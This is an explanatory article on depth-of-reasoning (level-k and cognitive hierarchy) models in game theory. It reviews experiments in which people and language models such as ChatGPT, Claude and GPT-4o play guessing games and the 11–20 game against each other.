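# When AI agents misjudge how deeply others reason about them

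## What depth of reasoning is, and how two agents can misjudge it

Depth of reasoning is the number of steps an agent takes in working out "what will the other do, given what they expect of me?" before it acts. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. AI systems now drive cars, set prices and bargain, so they have to predict people and one another, and people have to predict them. Each prediction requires an assumption about how deeply the other side reasons.

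The economists Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the standard theory in the 1990s, from experiments in which people did not play an unfamiliar game as older theory predicted. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, had already written in 1935 that the chain of guesses about each other's reactions "breaks off comparatively soon" (quoted in Liu and Ziegler, 2025, *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*). If every agent's reasoning stops somewhere, each agent has to guess where the others stop, and it can guess wrong.

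### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment on different roads. Each can go or wait. There is no traffic light, no right of way and no time to signal. Suppose the simplest kind of driver, called level-0, goes without considering the other car. A level-1 driver assumes the other is level-0, expects it to go, and waits. A level-2 driver assumes the other is level-1, expects it to wait, and goes. A level-3 driver assumes the other is level-2, expects it to go, and waits. The choice keeps alternating at higher levels.

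| | Level-0 (goes) | Level-1 (waits) | Level-2 (goes) | Level-3 (waits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 (goes) | collision | safe | collision | safe |
| Level-1 (waits) | safe | standstill | safe | standstill |
| Level-2 (goes) | collision | safe | collision | safe |
| Level-3 (waits) | safe | standstill | safe | standstill |

Two agents at even levels collide, two at odd levels both wait at an empty crossing, and one of each pass safely. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the field, describes the same alternation for two players who each decide whether to enter a market with room for one.

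At the crossing, trouble comes from equal depth, though one might expect it to come from a gap. No pair on the diagonal of the table, where both drivers reason at the same depth, gets across. Reasoning more deeply doesn't help if both drivers do it. Two level-2 drivers, each confident that the other will wait, crash just as two level-0 drivers do.

At most one of the two drivers can be right about the other's depth, and often neither is. A level-k driver assumes that the other is level k − 1. If that is correct, the other driver assumes that the first is level k − 2, and is wrong by two levels.

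A wrong belief about depth can still give a right prediction. When a level-3 driver meets a level-0 driver, it expects level-2, which is off by two, but level-0 and level-2 drivers both go, so waiting is the correct choice. A driver of level-1 or higher predicts the other's action correctly whenever their depths differ by an odd number. Two agents whose depths differ by one, the simplest case, have *aligned orders*. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-2 driver is right about both the other's depth and its action. The level-1 driver predicts the action correctly but is wrong about the reasoning behind it, and nothing that happens at the crossing will correct that mistake.

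A *depth mismatch* occurs when one agent assumes that another reasons at a different depth than it actually does. Mismatches appear throughout the table, but they do harm only when they cause a wrong prediction and acting on it leads to a bad outcome. The severity varies, from a few seconds' delay for two level-1 drivers to wrecked cars for two level-2 drivers.

An *adaptive agent* tries to avoid the problem by estimating the other agent's depth from its behaviour and adjusting its own response. But a car that goes could be level-0, level-2 or level-4, so an observer at the crossing learns only whether the car's level is even or odd. That is enough for another crossing of the same kind, but not for a setting where level-0 and level-2 act differently.

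### Best responses, levels and mixtures

Suppose the driver who passes first gets a payoff of 2 and the driver who passes second gets 1. If neither moves, both get 0. If they crash, both get −10.

A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent believes others will do. If a driver is sure the other will go, the best response is to wait (1 against −10), and if the driver is sure the other will wait, it is to go (2 against 0). If the driver is unsure, let p be the probability that the other goes. The expected payoff is then 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p, for going and p for waiting. So going is better only if p is below 2/13, about 15 percent.

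A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. The crossing has two obvious ones: the first car goes and the second waits, or the reverse. In a third, each driver goes with probability 2/13, so exactly one car passes in only about a quarter of encounters. Either of the first two would suit both drivers, but they can't tell from the definition which one they are in. Crawford and colleagues regard equilibrium as a good description of players with enough experience of similar games, because learning tends to lead to it. They doubt that people reach correct beliefs about each other by thought alone, as equilibrium would require on a first encounter.

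A *level-k model* does not require agents' beliefs to be correct. A *level-0* agent acts without predicting others, and researchers must specify how it acts in each study. For every k from 1 upwards, a level-k agent chooses its best response on the assumption that every other agent is exactly level k − 1. The agent is perfectly rational given this assumption, but the assumption is usually false. Papers in AI and psychology tend to count the same steps as *orders of theory of mind* (ToM), the capacity to attribute beliefs and aims to others. A ToM-1 agent corresponds to level-1, a ToM-2 agent to level-2, and so on.

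It is a little odd to suppose that a level-4 agent, having thought of levels 0 to 3, should expect to meet only level-3. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant, the *cognitive hierarchy model*, in which a level-k agent expects a mixture of all lower levels. They start from the share f(k) of agents in the population who carry out k steps. Each step makes more demands on working memory than the one before, so they let the ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) shrink in proportion to 1/k. That gives the Poisson distribution:

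$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-t}\, t^k}{k!}$$

The single parameter t is the average depth in the population. With t = 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues found to fit many laboratory games, 22 percent of agents are level-0, 33 percent level-1, 25 percent level-2, 13 percent level-3, and the remaining 7 percent reason more deeply. Later researchers often reuse this value unchanged. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses it as the benchmark for 1,500 games that had no human data.

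A level-k agent in this model knows the relative shares of the levels below its own and ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far as it does. Its belief that another agent is level-h, for any h below k, is therefore

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}$$

With t = 1.5, a level-2 agent expects level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. A level-3 agent expects levels 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31.

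The odd-even rule breaks down when these drivers meet at the crossing. A level-2 driver now sees a 40 percent chance that the other driver is level-0 and will go, far above the 15 percent threshold, so it waits. Drivers at every higher level put that chance at 22 percent or more, so they wait too. Collisions now happen only when two level-0 drivers meet, which is 5 percent of encounters, while about 60 percent of encounters end in a standstill. If the loss from a crash were 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be one half and the level-2 driver would go. The alternation in the table therefore depends on the strict level-k model's assumption that agents are certain about each other's depth. When agents allow for doubt and have a lot to lose, they act more cautiously and their behavior varies less with their level.

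Researchers have not settled which model describes people better. Camerer and colleagues point out that in their model an agent's expectations become more accurate as its depth grows. Strict level-k agents become less accurate: with t = 1.5, a level-4 agent who expects only level-3 agents ignores 87 percent of the population. However, Crawford and colleagues wrote in 2012 that no study had clearly separated the two models by people's decisions, and that records of which payoffs people looked up before deciding favoured strict level-k.

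The two camps also disagree about whether level-0 agents exist. The Poisson formula always includes some, and their share depends heavily on t. Wright and Leyton-Brown note in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) that lowering t from 1.5 to 1.12 raises the share from 22 to 33 percent. Crawford and colleagues find that estimates without the Poisson constraint usually put it at or near zero. They interpret level-0 agents as existing only in a level-1 agent's idea of other people, like the reckless driver a level-1 driver waits for.

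### Ability, choice and belief

An observer who has established that a driver acts as level-1 cannot tell from the action alone why it acts at that level. The driver may be unable to think further. It may be able to, but judge that another step is not worth the effort. Or it may have thought several steps further and concluded that the other car is level-0. These explanations concern, respectively, what an agent can do, what it chooses to do and what it believes about others.

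Liu and Ziegler argue that the word "level" has been ambiguous in this way from the start. In their formal version of the theory, every agent can reason without limit, but a level-k agent behaves as if it stopped after k steps because it believes that all others are below level k and that further steps would change nothing. The same data therefore fit both a population of limited thinkers and a population of unlimited thinkers with a low opinion of each other's reasoning. The difference matters to anyone who has to predict these agents, because the unlimited thinkers will change their behaviour as soon as they change that opinion, which the limited thinkers can't do.

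*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) treats depth of reasoning as partly a choice. In its model, an agent acts as if it weighed the effort of thinking further against the benefit. The effort depends on the agent's abilities and the benefit on the game's payoffs, so the same person may think further when more money is at stake. How much of that depth appears in the agent's behaviour then depends on its beliefs about its opponent. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) gives the example of someone who understands five steps but plays as level-3, because that is the best response to an opponent they believe is level-2.

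The 2017 paper also contains a way to tell ability from belief, which the two economists call the tutorial method. A player who has acted as level-3 gets a lesson on the strategic structure of the game that doesn't cover how people usually play it. She then plays again, against people who have not had the lesson. If she stopped at level-3 because of what she believed about her opponents, the lesson gives her no reason to change. If she moves to a higher level, her own understanding must have been limiting her.

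Alaoui and Penta tried this and a related method on 180 students in Barcelona, using a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets at least 20 more tokens, and if the numbers are equal, both players get 10 more. The natural level-0 choice is 20, level-1 names 19, level-2 names 18, and so on, so nearly every action belongs to a single level, unlike at the crossing. For a large fraction of the students, ability was the limit when they faced opponents they thought were more sophisticated. In other treatments, the researchers raised the stakes for one player while holding the opponent's situation fixed, and concluded that many students also consider how much reason the *opponent* has to think hard.

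The tutorial results suggest that how far people reason depends mostly on what they believe about their opponent when the opponent seems shallow, and that their own ability starts to matter when the opponent seems deep. The explanation therefore seems less simple than Crawford and colleagues had suspected. They thought people stop early mainly because they expect others to, but called the evidence inconclusive.

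An observed level is therefore poor evidence of a fixed trait. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber tested whether individuals keep their level from one game to another. They mostly did within one family of similar games, but in a second family there was virtually no correlation, and even the ranking of who reasoned more deeply than whom did not hold up. An agent that measures a partner's depth in one setting and relies on that measurement in another runs a considerable risk of misjudging the partner. Programs add a complication, because a designer who hard-codes a level-1 planner fixes its ability, its choice and its belief about everyone else in a single decision.

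### How payoffs turn a mismatch into an accident, exploitation or a convention

A mismatch can end in an accident, which hurts both agents. It can end in *exploitation*, where one agent gains at the other's expense by predicting or steering what the other believes. Or it can settle into a *convention*, a pattern of behaviour that persists because each agent does best to follow it while the others do. Knowing both agents' depths of reasoning is not enough to predict which outcome will occur.

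Suppose a level-1 agent meets a level-2 agent and wrongly assumes the other is level-0. At the crossing, the level-1 driver waits, the level-2 driver goes, and nobody is hurt. If the same two cars meet every morning, this pattern can last for years, because neither driver gains by being the only one to change.

Suppose the same two agents play hide-and-seek with two boxes, where a level-0 seeker always looks in the left one. The level-1 hider expects this and uses the right box. The level-2 seeker expects a level-1 hider, looks in the right box, and wins every round until the hider catches on. The agents' depths and the mistake about them are the same as before, but the seeker's gain is now the hider's loss, so the mistake hurts the hider every round. In the earlier crossing example, two level-2 drivers would have an accident.

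Payoffs also determine whether the deeper reasoner does better than the other player. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) studies a game in which two players want to meet, but each prefers a different place, and both get nothing if they miss each other. It predicts that a pair who agree that one of them is the deeper thinker will meet more often than a pair who consider themselves equals. It also predicts that the first pair will meet at the *shallower* player's favourite place, because the shallower player stops reasoning at the option it likes best, and the deeper player foresees this and goes there too.

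In one experiment, students took a reasoning test, and the researchers told the highest and lowest scorers which group they were in. When the favourite place paid slightly more than the other (51 versus 50), 54 percent of the high scorers insisted on their own favourite against another high scorer, and 35 percent did so against a low scorer. When the payoffs were 70 versus 50, the figures were 68 and 37 percent. The low scorers did not behave significantly differently depending on their opponent.

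The effect on who got their way was large. In the smaller-stakes game, 41 percent of mixed pairs met at the low scorer's favourite place, and no single outcome was that common among pairs with equal labels. The effect on whether pairs met at all looks smaller. The published shares, multiplied out, imply that about 54 percent of mixed pairs met somewhere, against roughly 50 percent of equal pairs. With the larger stakes, 53 percent of mixed pairs met, against 44 percent of pairs with two high scorers and 50 percent of pairs with two low scorers.

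The advantage reverses if the payoffs are changed so that both players lose money when both insist. Insisting now risks the biggest loss, so a player who leans towards it has a reason to keep thinking, and tends to stop once they lean towards giving way. The deeper reasoner expects this and insists. Alaoui and colleagues predicted the reversal and report that their results support it. The crossing is a game of this kind, since a crash is worse than a standstill, so the driver who reasons more deeply should be the one who goes first.

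### The dependence on level-0

All of these predictions depend on an assumption about what level-0 does, and this is the main weakness of the theory. The level-0 driver above goes. If it waited instead, level-1 would go, level-2 would wait, and every prediction in the table would be reversed. Knowing that a driver is level-2 therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will go or wait.

Most studies assume that level-0 picks at random, with equal probability for each action. Camerer and colleagues called this a placeholder, and Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, observe that almost all later work has kept it. At the crossing, a random level-0 makes level-1 wait, because a 50 percent chance of a crash is too high. Level-1 would go if a clash only left both players with zero. The market game of Crawford and colleagues has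 that payoff and a random level-0, so the odd levels are the ones that enter. Where random choice makes little sense as a starting point, researchers replace it. When players send messages, level-0 usually tells the truth and believes what it hears, and when some options have eye-catching labels, level-0 favours those.

Each replacement is reasonable on its own, but they give the modeller too much freedom. Liu and Ziegler prove that if agents expect to meet only lower-level agents, and the modeller may choose level-0 behaviour freely, then the theory can accommodate every action that is a best response to some belief. For any such action, the modeller can have level-0 behave as that belief predicts. A level-1 agent will then take the action, and so may any higher-level agent who expects to meet level-0. At the crossing, going and waiting are each a best response to some belief, so a theory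 with a free level-0 rules out neither.

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested the obvious remedy of fixing level-0 in one game and carrying it over unchanged to the next. People played three games with the same labelled options: one in which players try to match, one in which they try to differ, and hide-and-seek. If level-0 responds only to the labels, it must do the same thing in all three games. This yields predictions that don't require guessing which label stands out, but the predictions failed. Earlier researchers had fitted level-k models to hide-and-seek data with good results, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues warn that such a fit can be a false positive when level-0 is chosen after the fact.

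## Guessing games between people and language models

A game about numbers leaves less room for argument over level-0 than one with labelled boxes. In the *guessing game*, which economists also call the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share it. Someone who picks without a thought for the others could land anywhere in the range, so researchers usually let level-0 choose at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, a level-3 player picks 14.8, and in general

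$$x_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

The guesses shrink towards zero, and everyone choosing zero is the Nash equilibrium, because anyone who alone picks a higher number loses. Players can also reach zero without assuming a level-0 player. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If nobody does, two-thirds of the average can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6, and each further round reduces it by another third.

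### How far people go

In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, students guessed about 37 on average. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, note that none of her players chose zero and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, give lower averages of about 25 for people who took the question home, 23 for readers who entered newspaper contests and 17 for game theorists. Solving the formula for k gives a depth of about 0.9 for laboratory players, 1.9 for the newspaper readers and 2.6 for the theorists.

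With an average of 37, the target is about 24.5, so the level-2 guess comes closest. Among the newspaper readers, the target was 15.4, and the level-3 guess almost hits it. Winning takes about one more step of reasoning than the average player took. Someone who reasons flawlessly and assumes that everyone else does too guesses the equilibrium and loses both contests. When people play repeatedly and see the results, their guesses fall towards zero, so the equilibrium becomes a better guess the longer a group plays.

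Some high guesses have nothing to do with beliefs about others. With only two players, zero can't lose whatever the opponent picks, because the target is a third of the sum and therefore always lies nearer to the lower number. Yet Alekseenko and colleagues report that only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of audiences at conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose zero in the two-player game. Many of the others had presumably not understood the game.

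In 2012, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published an older version of the 11–20 game that Alaoui and Penta used. In that version, players also receive the number they name, but the bonus for naming exactly one less than the other player is always 20, and ties earn nothing extra. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) estimated reasoning levels from the choices of the original 108 players and found mainly level-2 and level-3, which correspond to naming 18 and 17.

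Misjudging an opponent by one step can greatly reduce a player's payoff in this game. Against someone who names 18, naming 17 earns 37, but naming 16 earns only 16, less than the 20 guaranteed by naming 20. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player could always do better by undercutting the other or going back up to 20. In equilibrium, both players randomise. Naming a number s earns, on average, s plus 20 times the probability that the other player names s + 1. For every number from 15 to 20 to earn an average of 20, the other player must name 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 with probabilities of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent, and 15 the remaining 25 percent of the time.

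### Adjusting to the opponent

People guess differently when they know something about the other players. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) cites a 2012 experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues in which subjects picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. This fits Alaoui and Penta's results from the 11–20 game.

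Adjusting to an opponent seems to require some cognitive ability. In the literature that Alekseenko and colleagues review, people with high scores on cognitive tests respond more to their opponents' ability, while people below a certain threshold don't respond to it at all. Players may also prefer a sophisticated opponent, perhaps because they find one easier to predict. In one experiment, 72 percent of players thought they could predict a game theorist better than a grandmother, and the same share would rather play against the theorist.

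A choice alone doesn't show which belief produced it. Gill and Rosokha (2026) make this point in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, using data from 394 students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The students played 25 games against changing partners, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Before each game, they chose one of ten plans for the whole game, such as "always defect". In the first and last games, they also estimated how often others would choose each plan.

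Suppose two students both choose to always defect. One thinks that others pick among the ten plans at random, which makes her level-1. The other expects her partner to always defect too, which is a level-2 belief. Their stated beliefs distinguish them even though they play the same way. Stated beliefs also help to exclude people who arrived at the same plan through confusion or imitation. When Gill and Rosokha required both the plan and the beliefs to fit, within a margin of error, they could still classify a substantial fraction of the students as level-1 or level-2. Students with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be level-2, and students were more likely to be level-2 in their last game than in their first.

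### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

Players have a lifetime of experience to help them predict what another person will guess, but much less to help them predict the guess of a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that has learned to produce text from a large body of human writing. Barak and Costa-Gomes ran the first controlled experiment, with money at stake, on how people play the guessing game against such programs.

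Seventy-two students played in groups of three for a £3 prize in April 2024. Each first played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced language models. Nobody learned the results until the end. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by about 7. The share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 percent, which accounts for much of the difference between the average guesses.

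When asked why, six of the eleven students who chose zero against the models wrote that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four thought the models would cooperate, so that all three players would choose zero and share the prize. The researchers had not expected this reason. The remaining student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Players could share the prize by all choosing the same number, whatever it was, but zero is the obvious choice for a player who knows the equilibrium.

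One weakness of the design is that students played all the games against people first, so some may simply have understood the game better by the time they played the models. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task, and without that session the gap shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros is somewhat more robust, at 17 percent against 6, but it also falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to the strongest reasoners, but they report the size of that group inconsistently, as 12 students in one calculation and 17 in another.

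The students who expected zero placed the models at the top of the reasoning hierarchy, when the models' choices belonged at the bottom. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, and both chose 50. Claude explained that 50 balanced the risk of going too high against the risk of going too low. ChatGPT thought 50 was likely to be close to the average, which may be true, but the game does not reward guessing the average.

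The mistake cost these students nothing. If two opponents choose 50 and the third player chooses x, the target is two-thirds of (100 + x)/3. The third player wins if this lies below the midpoint between x and 50:

$$\frac{2(100+x)}{9} < \frac{x+50}{2}$$

This simplifies to x > −10, so every number below 50 wins. A student who chose zero, believing that both models would also choose zero, expected to win £1, a third of the prize, but won the full £3.

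The students who chose zero were lucky in two ways. First, the two models chose the same number. If one had chosen 50 and the other 33, a student at zero would have lost to the model at 33. Second, the group had only three players. If a student acted on the same belief about language models and chose zero against seventeen opponents at 50, the target would be 31.5 and the seventeen would share the prize, because a single zero barely moves the average in a group of eighteen. A lone player would need a number above 14 to beat them.

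### Models that think too highly of people

Most models released since ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) and Claude 2 (2023) have erred in the opposite direction, choosing numbers well below people's. Alekseenko and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They recreated sixteen settings from earlier human experiments, told each model who its opponents were, and collected fifty answers per model in each setting. The table gives average guesses for three groups of opponents in an eighteen-player game. The second column shows what people in each group chose when they played one another, and the third shows two-thirds of that, roughly the number a newcomer should aim for.

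| Opponents | People's average | Two-thirds of it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

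Alekseenko and colleagues conclude from comparing the models' guesses with people's that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. The comparison supports this, but it overstates the models' error, because the winning number is also well below people's average. Compared with the winning numbers in the third column, GPT-4o's guess is only slightly too low for the mixed students. Claude's is close to ideal for the economics students, against whom four of the five models guessed too high. Llama is the clear case of overestimation. It played close to the equilibrium against ordinary students and would almost always have lost. Against the conference audience, the two GPT models guessed higher than the experts did and so underestimated them.

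All five models did respond to the description of the other players. Gemini averaged 0.4 when the others were described as having scored high on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the habit of checking an intuitive answer, and 24.9 when they were described as having scored low. Claude's average rose from 8.5 to 27.9, and that of GPT-4o mini, the least responsive model, rose from 19.4 to 23.9. In a three-player game, every model also chose a higher number against angry opponents than against calm ones.

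It is less clear that the model was predicting what *others* would do, because the prompt also told it that it belonged to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that guesses high against low scorers may be predicting that they will reason less deeply, or it may be imitating a low scorer. An agent that deals with people as itself needs the first ability, but this experiment can't distinguish it from the second.

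Rephrasing the prompt with synonyms also changed the models' guesses. GPT-4o mini's average against the mixed students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, a shift from level-2 to level-1, while Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. The overall pattern across settings held, but a depth estimate for one model from one prompt isn't very reliable.

### Reasoning models and prompts that add depth

Part of the difference between models comes from training. Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The standard models were GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024). The reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-preview (2024), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2024) and Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode (2025). Each model answered each question 100 times.

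Kader and Lee estimated the average number of reasoning steps, the parameter t of the cognitive hierarchy model, in an eleven-player guessing game. Their estimates were 4.4 for o1-preview, 4.0 for Claude 4 and 2.5 for the third reasoning model. Estimates for the older models ranged from 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 to 2.9 for Claude 3.5, which was higher than the third reasoning model. The estimate for Nagel's students is zero, with a margin of error reaching up to 1.1. An estimate of zero is hard to take literally for people whose guesses averaged 37, and it suggests that a model with a single parameter fits these data badly.

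The depth did not carry over to other games. When the target was four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess towards 100, the estimated depth fell to about 1 for o1-preview and to zero for all the other models. Kader and Lee suspect that the training data is the cause, since the literature mostly discusses versions where the numbers go down. In the 11–20 game, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched people. The other five models showed little beyond level-1, and o1-preview and Claude 4 often gave answers that looked like level-0 or random choice. It is odd that a program can lead in one textbook game and trail students in the next, although Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels also fail to carry over between families of games.

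Zhang and colleagues tried to add the missing depth by having the model predict its opponents first. Their method starts a separate session of the model to predict each opponent at a chosen level, and may start further sessions to predict what that opponent expects. It then asks for the best reply to the predictions. They tested it on GPT-4 in a game where the target was 0.8 of the average guess. With a plain prompt, GPT-4's first guesses corresponded to a depth of 0.25. One layer of prediction raised this to 1.2, and two layers raised it to 1.9, about the same as the newspaper readers.

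Whether the extra layer helped depended on the opponents. In games with four opponents who used the plain prompt, a player with one layer of prediction won 82 percent of the rounds and a player with two layers won 77 percent. Against opponents who used one layer, the player with one layer won 52 percent and the player with two won 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depends on depth relative to the opponent, and that going two levels deeper may bring diminishing returns. The differences between one layer and two are small for ten games of ten rounds each, but they are in the direction the level-k model predicts.

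### Separating the belief from the reply

A wrong guess can come from a wrong belief about the opponent or from a bad reply to a correct belief. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models, nearly all released in 2025, for each error separately. They used the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new game that consists only of a table of payoffs, so no model could have read about it.

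The researchers first told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and asked for the best reply. Most models managed this even at considerable depth, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Many failures in the guessing game were arithmetic errors, and accepting a wider range of answers often improved the scores. The researchers then stopped telling the models how deeply the opponent reasoned and varied only the opponent's identity. The table shows the level each model chose most often in the guessing game.

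| Model | Against a person | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
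| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

Most of these models stopped at level-2 against a person, which is the right level against Nagel's students but one step short against newspaper readers. They could have gone further, so their observed level, like that of many people, reflects what they believe about their opponent more than a limit on their reasoning. Some of the models that stopped early against another language model wrote that it had learned from human text and so would probably think only a step further than people do.

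When playing against copies of itself, every model immediately chose the equilibrium, zero. The expectation that the copies will choose zero is self-fulfilling, because if they all expect zero and choose it, they are all right, even though they have learned nothing about how the others reason. This is a simple example of a convention. The belief that language models in general play the equilibrium lacks this support, as the students' opponents showed when they answered 50 twice.

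In the 11–20 game, where the equilibrium requires players to randomise, several models correctly named the concept in their written reasoning but failed to apply it. They chose the same number, or the same few, in run after run, even when the researchers raised the setting that makes a model's output more random. An opponent who notices this pattern can exploit it. For example, naming 18 against a model that always names 19 pays 38 every time.

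Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, studied the harder problem of inferring an opponent's depth from its behaviour. In August 2026 they reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. These are the most recent models in any of these studies, none of which tested the models of late 2026. In their four games, every level up to at least the ninth has a different action, which removes the ambiguity between level-0 and level-2 at the crossing. In one game, five players sit in a ring and the correct number rises and falls from one level to the next, so a model can't find it by subtracting the same amount at each step.

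When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude did so in only 41 to 54 percent, but it was almost always within one level. Beyond the fourth level, it kept stopping one step short, though the steps it took were correct.

The other test gave the models thirty of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. They still got 81 to 91 percent right in a disguised version of the 11–20 game, and 55 to 66 percent in the ring game. In an auction where losers also pay their bids, accuracy was 10 to 18 percent, though most answers were off by only one level. In a game where two players each demand a share of a fixed sum, it was below 3 percent. These figures are for opponents who made few mistakes, and the models did worse when opponents made more.

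When the opponent was level-0, the models correctly identified its behaviour in their written reasoning and needed only to choose the best reply to it. Instead, they kept reasoning and ended several levels too deep. One would expect the opposite error from a program that can calculate but can't read its opponent: it would misjudge the opponent's behaviour, then reply correctly to what it had predicted. All four models did better in trials where their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected *them* to do. For Claude the figures were 40 percent with such reasoning and 19 percent without it, although it reasoned this way in only 6 percent of trials. This is a correlation, and the easier trials may have prompted such reasoning more often.

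### Copies of one model

Copies of one language model may not differ in reasoning depth the way people do. Teo (2026) examined this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models from 2024. The sizes ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Thirty copies at a time played a single round of the guessing game. At each size, the guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning.

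The largest model chose 44.44 at every randomness setting, with almost no variation. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the highest number left after two rounds of ruling out numbers that are too high, and it isn't in the sequence that starts from 50. The model seems to have eliminated numbers for two rounds, stopped before reaching zero, and chosen the highest one left. Different modellers could call this level-0, level-1 or something else, so the guessing game doesn't settle the problem of level-0 as neatly as it first appears to.

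Small technical choices changed the results a lot. The 3-billion-parameter model's guesses averaged 0.9 when Teo compressed it heavily, 44.5 with lighter compression and 39 with even less. A researcher who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the model played almost exactly as game theory prescribes.

In Teo's simulations, adding randomness spread a model's guesses more widely around its most common guess but didn't create the separate clusters that people form. Mixing differently configured models helped. On a measure of spread where people score 0.200, a single configuration reached 0.109 and a mixture 0.179. Because copies of one model guess so similarly, anyone who estimates one copy's depth of reasoning will be right or wrong about all of them. This similarity can affect who wins the three-player game, since a guess of zero beats two opponents who choose the same number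 but can lose to two who choose different ones.

Teo also ran a ten-round game to see whether the models revise their views of one another. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, but all four earn more if everyone gives than if no one does. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, randomness, compression, training and instruction wording. People's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens per round as they see others hold back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly at every size. Even when the instructions announced the final round, the largest model nearly always kept giving the same amount.

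Teo concludes that each model retrieves a fixed level for a type of game and keeps it. The evidence that models retrieve a level is weaker than the evidence that they keep it. In the pot game, every selfish player from level-1 upwards gives nothing, so we can't infer a player's level from its contributions, only that these models hardly reacted to what happened.

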